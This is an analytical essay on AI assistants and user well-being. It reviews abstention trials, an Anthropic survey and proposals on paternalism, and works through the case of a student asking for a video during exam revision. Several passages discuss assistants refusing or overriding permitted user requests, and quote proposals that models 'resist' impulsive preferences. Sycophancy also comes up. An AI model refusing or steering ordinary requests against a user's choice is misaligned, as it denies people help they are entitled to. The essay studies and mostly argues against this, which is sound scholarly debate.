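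These effects are small, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed modest changes in mood and broader well-being. Neither differed significantly between the groups. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel more sociable. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. Adjusting for this gave similar results. The later figure of 0.16 is hard to interpret because people in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others. All participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial excluded the people most attached to it.

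Zhao and colleagues' findings support the claim that a useful product can leave people somewhat lonelier, but they do not show that training on ratings is to blame. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and some of those who abstained said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to an AI. A man might ask his assistant for a recipe instead of ringing his sister, get a good one, and rate it just as highly a month later as he did at the time. Neither rating would record the phone call he didn't make. The chapter's argument about short-term gratification does not cover this kind of loss, and a developer could eliminate sycophancy without reducing it.

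Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) draws on surveys and usage records. Its main finding is that people's well-being tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September. On the Claude.ai website and app, minutes of use, active days and number of conversations had almost no relationship with life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge or relationships. People who said they used AI deliberately scored higher on all four, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge.

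A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the differences between people, and one of 0.17 for about 3%. Temperament may explain part of even these small shares, since people who feel in charge of their lives will probably report both deliberate use and greater well-being. The company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, has a commercial interest in the answer, and lost more than two-thirds of its sample by September. It says the study cannot establish cause and effect.

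The survey still bears on the first step of the argument, which infers what people want from what they do. While 86% of participants called their use a deliberate choice, 38% said they sometimes reached for AI out of habit, and a usage log doesn't distinguish between the two. If minutes of use are unrelated to well-being, neither a company nor its critics can treat high engagement as proof that an assistant benefits or harms people.

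The data on young adults also offer slight evidence of co-adaptation. Between March and September, people's ratings of their own capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, but by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Faisal reports that one in four of these young adults thought AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of participants aged 45 or older. But rising use of Claude did not explain the decline, and many young people start college or a new job in September, which could temporarily make them feel less capable.

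### Where the findings pull apart

Fang and colleagues found that heavier users were lonelier, but Anthropic found almost no link between amount of use and how people rated their relationships. The two studies differed in their products, questions and participants, and neither shows the effect of using an assistant for longer. The abstention trial doesn't show this either, because it compared use with no use. In that trial, people who had spent more time on AI each day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, which fits Anthropic's finding.

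The findings on length of use are harder to reconcile. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer gained more from giving up AI, perhaps because it had become part of more of their routines. Yet according to Faisal, Anthropic found that how long people had used Claude was almost unrelated to their well-being. If years of use gradually weakened people's friendships, long-standing users should on average report worse relationships, but they might not if people with full social lives tended to start early or unhappy users tended to leave. A trial that followed new users for several years could distinguish these explanations, but it will become harder to run as the number of people who have never used an assistant shrinks.

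### Telling short-term from long-term preferences

The chapter's fourth recommendation is that assistants should distinguish short-term from long-term preferences, and revealed from ideal ones, and should not put too much weight on immediate satisfaction. These two distinctions are easy to confuse. A tired nurse who wants an hour of silly videos has a short-term preference that she might well keep with full information and time to think. A man who has spent ten years pursuing a career to please his father has a long-term preference that he might drop under the same conditions. An assistant that treated every long-term goal as what the user really wants would nag the nurse about her videos and encourage the man to continue a career he might not want.

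A developer could ask people whether they meant to spend their time as they did, and whether they would do it again. Asking people to rate advice later would catch some of the messages they regretted sending. To catch false beliefs that users still hold, the developer would need to check whether the assistant's claims were true. Finding out whether the assistant displaces time with other people would take experiments that compare groups of users over months. For example, the assistant could sometimes suggest that users in one group ask a friend, and the developer could measure whether those users see more of other people. Tomašev and colleagues offer no formula for weighing the results against what a user wants now, and call that balance one of the most important open questions in assistant design.

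## When may an assistant act for a user's good?

Tomašev and colleagues don't settle how an assistant should weigh what a user wants now against the user's long-term good. The sixth chapter has no section on paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. They ask only that assistants support users' well-being while respecting their stated preferences and wishes, and they suggest that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. Offering a choice of plans helps little when a user has seen the alternatives and still wants something she will regret. Gabriel and colleagues set firmer limits in other chapters.

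### What the other chapters allow

The second chapter, which defines an assistant, ties its behaviour to the user's expectations as well as her instructions. An assistant should act only within the goals she sets, avoid methods that would surprise her, and check with her before doing anything she might not expect. If a man asks his assistant to cut his monthly spending, he may well expect it to cancel a streaming service he never uses, but probably not his gym membership, so it should ask him before cancelling that.

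In the fifth chapter, Gabriel and colleagues tentatively propose that an assistant is aligned with its users if it helps them "when they ask to be benefitted, in the way they expect to be benefitted". They worry that people who depend on benevolent assistants could lose control of their own lives. An assistant that secretly replaced a smoker's cigarette order with nicotine patches might improve his health, but it would not meet this condition because he neither asked for the change nor expected it. The condition is less clear about a user who asks for something that would harm her and does not ask for help. Gabriel and colleagues ask whether an assistant should follow such instructions, but give no direct answer.

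Chapter 11 sets a minimal standard for relationships between people and assistants, ruling out certain failings and leaving users to decide what a good relationship would be. Gabriel and colleagues take their account of consent from medical ethics, where consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, knows the relevant facts, and is not controlled by anyone else. They also recommend exploring shared decision-making, in which a doctor contributes medical knowledge, a patient contributes knowledge of her circumstances and values, and the two decide together. Gabriel and colleagues think this would make assistants less likely to take paternalistic decisions that conflict with users' own view of their interests. They mention strict time limits only as something parents might set for children. For adults, they suggest nothing stronger than a pop-up warning after long use, and they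 present both ideas as open design questions.

### Revision at 11 pm

A student with an exam on Friday asks her assistant on Monday to keep her revising until midnight every evening. At 11 pm on Wednesday, she asks it to find her something funny to watch. The assistant could do so, refuse, or remind her of Monday's request and let her choose.

If the assistant simply obeys her later request, Monday's request was pointless, because she made it for a time when she expected to want something else.

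By refusing, the assistant would take Monday's request seriously but assume too much. She may have finished early, or have a headache, or have noticed that she learns nothing after eleven. She also may not have expected "keep me to my revision" to mean that the assistant would refuse her. And she can get round a refusal by opening another app, unless the assistant controls her devices, which would make refusing a far more serious step.

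A reminder takes a few seconds and lets her supply facts the assistant lacks. Gabriel and colleagues do not discuss a case like this, but a reminder seems to fit their limits best. With it, the assistant gives her help she asked for, checks with her when two of her wishes conflict, and leaves the decision to her. The reminder does steer her a little, but at her request.

The reminder does not always produce the best results, however. Suppose that 60% of such late requests are lapses the student will regret, and the other 40% have a good reason behind them. Giving in to a lapse costs her 10 points, and so does refusing a reasonable request. A reminder costs 0.2 points in annoyance and talks her out of a fraction q of the lapses. The expected costs are:

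- obeying: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- refusing: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- reminding: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) + 0.2 = 6.2 − 6q

Reminding her has better results than refusing only if q, the chance that a reminder works, is above about 0.37. Below that, anyone who still thinks the choice should be hers needs a reason other than results. Gabriel and colleagues have such a reason because they value autonomy, but it would not persuade a hedonist, who thinks autonomy matters only through its effects on pleasure and pain.

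The answer could also change if she had told the assistant on Monday to refuse even if she begged, because a refusal would then be help she had asked for, in the way she expected. Gabriel and colleagues give no rule for deciding which request counts when a user has tried to bind herself in advance. A developer could let her choose on Monday how strong the commitment is and still let her cancel it after a delay, such as ten minutes, which would discourage an impulse without blocking a considered change of plan.

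### Where asking first falls short

Companies influence what their users expect. If the student's assistant has suggested videos every night for a year, another suggestion won't surprise her, and neither will the lack of a reminder. A defender of the report can reply that the assistant must still benefit her, and that Gabriel and colleagues want people's expectations to become better informed as they learn what assistants can do. This reply answers the objection when the harm is obvious. But in everyday use, when nobody knows whether one more video is good or bad for her, whether the suggestion is acceptable depends more on her expectations, which the company helped to form.

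Many people never ask for the help they need. The man whose friendships lapsed while he talked to his assistant may not see that anything is wrong. If a user mentioned chest pain while asking for a film, a strict reading of the condition would even stop the assistant from urging him to call an ambulance. Almost any intervention would count as requested, however, if simply using an assistant were an implicit request for it to look after one's interests. A better rule is that an assistant may offer unrequested help but may not impose it. Nearly everyone would expect a warning about chest pain, and the assistant could ask the lonely man whether he would like to arrange an evening with his friends. If he says no, the report's limits give the assistant little reason to persist, even if friendship is good for him whether or not he wants it.

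Consent can also go out of date. The student's request makes no sense once the exam is over, and a man who asked for help to spend less while unemployed may find that help a nuisance once he has a job. Gabriel and colleagues recognise that accepting terms and conditions on first use cannot cover everything that happens later, and they call for research on how to keep respecting users' autonomy without asking too much of them. Confirming ten standing requests every week would take 520 prompts a year, and many people would soon approve them without reading. Giving each request an end date, such as the day of the exam, would avoid most of those prompts. Renewal is less reassuring when a user has become emotionally dependent on the assistant, because the dependence may be why she keeps agreeing.

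The objection most relevant to the sixth chapter is that an assistant that waits for requests may serve the short-term wants that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. Candour partly answers this, because an assistant can be candid without overriding anyone. The woman with the café plan asked for an opinion, so telling her that the rent estimate is too low is the help she requested. Developers can therefore reduce flattery without paternalism. But candour doesn't help the man who asks for a recipe instead of ringing his sister, since he gets what he asked for in the way he expected. Within the report's limits, the assistant could offer to suggest people he might ask, and would suggest them only if he accepted.

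### When overriding someone could be justified

London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) offers a more exact test, based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation with others, play and control over one's environment. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each, and that people should otherwise be free to pursue their own idea of a good life, as long as they leave others the same basic entitlements.

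"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" calls a benefit weak if it merely adds an option, as a smart speaker does for someone who could already play music from a phone. A meaningful benefit improves a person's basic capabilities or helps her pursue her considered life plan. In the paper's model, *v* stands for her considered values and *u* for any other preference she might act on, such as a passing desire. Because *v* can have several parts, she does not have to put career and friendship on a single scale. A life is "maximal" for her if no available alternative is at least as good in every part and better in at least one.

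For example, suppose a student could lead three lives, which score (9, 4), (5, 7) and (4, 4) for career and friendship. The first two are maximal, but the third is not, because the second is better in both respects. London and Heidari hold that an interaction is permissible only if, for every maximal life, it leaves her an option at least as good. An assistant that closed off (5, 7) to protect her career would therefore wrong her, even though (9, 4) has the higher total.

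They allow that paternalism can sometimes be justified, and illustrate it with two friends on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other drags him off. Four conditions make this acceptable:

- The friend knows what he would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
- He is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
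- There is no way to tell him in time.
- The means are proportionate, so the friend may pull him off the train but may not injure him.

By this test, the assistant should not refuse the student her video. She knows about the exam, and the assistant can remind her of Monday's request if she has forgotten it. The third condition alone would rule out most overrides, because an assistant can usually speak to its user before acting. It might still allow an assistant to hold a payment to a suspected fraudster while trying to reach the account holder.

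The test is less useful for weakness of will. The student may know every relevant fact and still want the video. London and Heidari describe acting against one's considered values on a momentous matter as a breakdown in agency, but they permit overriding someone only when that person is ignorant of a fact. They also treat a person's values as fixed, although an assistant may have changed them. An assistant cannot observe those values directly, and London and Heidari do not currently intend developers to turn the model into software that checks compliance automatically.

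### Making flourishing the goal

The sixth chapter takes no position on whether assistants should raise well-being, but *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should. The team includes Tomašev and Verena Rieser, who both worked on the 2024 report, and researchers from Oxford, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can meet every safety constraint without doing people much good. They want systems that remain safe and also actively support flourishing, as users and communities define it.

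They separate "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. People who want a system that only follows instructions should be able to have one. The student's request on Monday is a clear example of consented guidance. Laukkonen and colleagues' comparison with lawyers and doctors suggests that the final choice on Wednesday should be hers, since a client relies on a lawyer's judgement but still decides what to do.

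Laukkonen and colleagues' technical proposals leave more room for overriding users. They want training data that would let models, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals. They also suggest that an assistant's memory could help it put reflective values ahead of impulsive requests. "Resist" could mean reminding the user of a goal or refusing the request, and someone has to decide which requests are impulsive. Elsewhere, they list as an open question when a system may "constrain, redirect or resist" what a user wants, which a developer would have to answer before following the training advice.

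"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also proposes judging assistants partly by whether users gain the skills to manage without them. This is useful because a refusal might get the student through Wednesday's revision without teaching her anything about managing her evenings, while a reminder leaves some of the managing to her.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would make consent part of the product's design. They call on companies to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks with them, and a coach challenges them. The coach must give brief reasons tied to the user's goals or to evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch roles. If the student had chosen a coach, it would presumably question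 her request for a video, then provide one if she still wanted it. Days or weeks later, the company would use optional follow-ups to learn whether users had regrets and were making progress towards their goals.

This proposal answers much of the worry about paternalism, but Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. The people most harmed by a flattering default assistant may never look for the coach. Making the coach the default would reach them, but would also challenge people who had not asked for it. The company also can't tell from a user's choice of a coach what that user means by well-being, so it still has to pick the outcomes it trains for. Even when a user has agreed to be helped, the help may not work. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people readily follow personal advice from AI without their well-being improving.

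Anthropic takes a different approach, asking Claude to consider well-being in ordinary use without a special mode. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. They want Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. It should give weight to her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and treat her as an intelligent adult who can determine what is good for her. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the way she asked. If she says her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

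The second example goes beyond the report's condition, since the user has not asked for help with stress. Askell and colleagues rely on judgement here because they think rigid rules can serve people badly. They fear that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Judgement would let Claude treat a student with a headache differently from one who is avoiding a hard chapter. They acknowledge that it also makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate, so the student could not be sure on Monday how firmly Claude would act on Wednesday. The document also describes intentions, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour might not always match them.

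### Whose interests the adviser serves

A user who agrees to guidance also has to trust the company that provides it. Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational AI should meet the standard of a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in another person's best interests. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers often have such duties, which forbid them to profit at a client's expense without the client's consent. Gabriel and colleagues had already suggested that the moral reasons behind these duties plausibly apply to developers whose assistants people depend on for essential needs.

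Erickson says the duty could in practice fall on the companies that design and deploy the systems. They would have to disclose conflicts of interest, protect private information and put users' interests ahead of engagement. If a streaming service paid the assistant's developer for recommendations, the student should know about the payment when the assistant suggests a video, whether or not it has reminded her about her revision.

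Erickson accepts that a duty to serve people's best interests could make an assistant overbearing, and gives the example of a user asking for tips on the best vape. The assistant could warn about the risks and still answer, acting as a trusted adviser and not as a moral authority. It could refuse to help with illegal or highly unethical acts. For cases in between, Erickson suggests considering how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and whether it affects other people. An hour of lost revision is a modest harm that affects only the student, which supports leaving the choice to her.

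How much control a fiduciary assistant should have depends on which kind of fiduciary it should resemble. Erickson's examples include parents and investment advisers. Both owe loyalty to the people in their care, but a parent may send a child to bed, while an adviser who disagrees with an adult client normally has to persuade the client. A fiduciary duty would forbid a company from keeping the student watching to earn advertising revenue, but it would not settle whether the assistant may refuse her the video.
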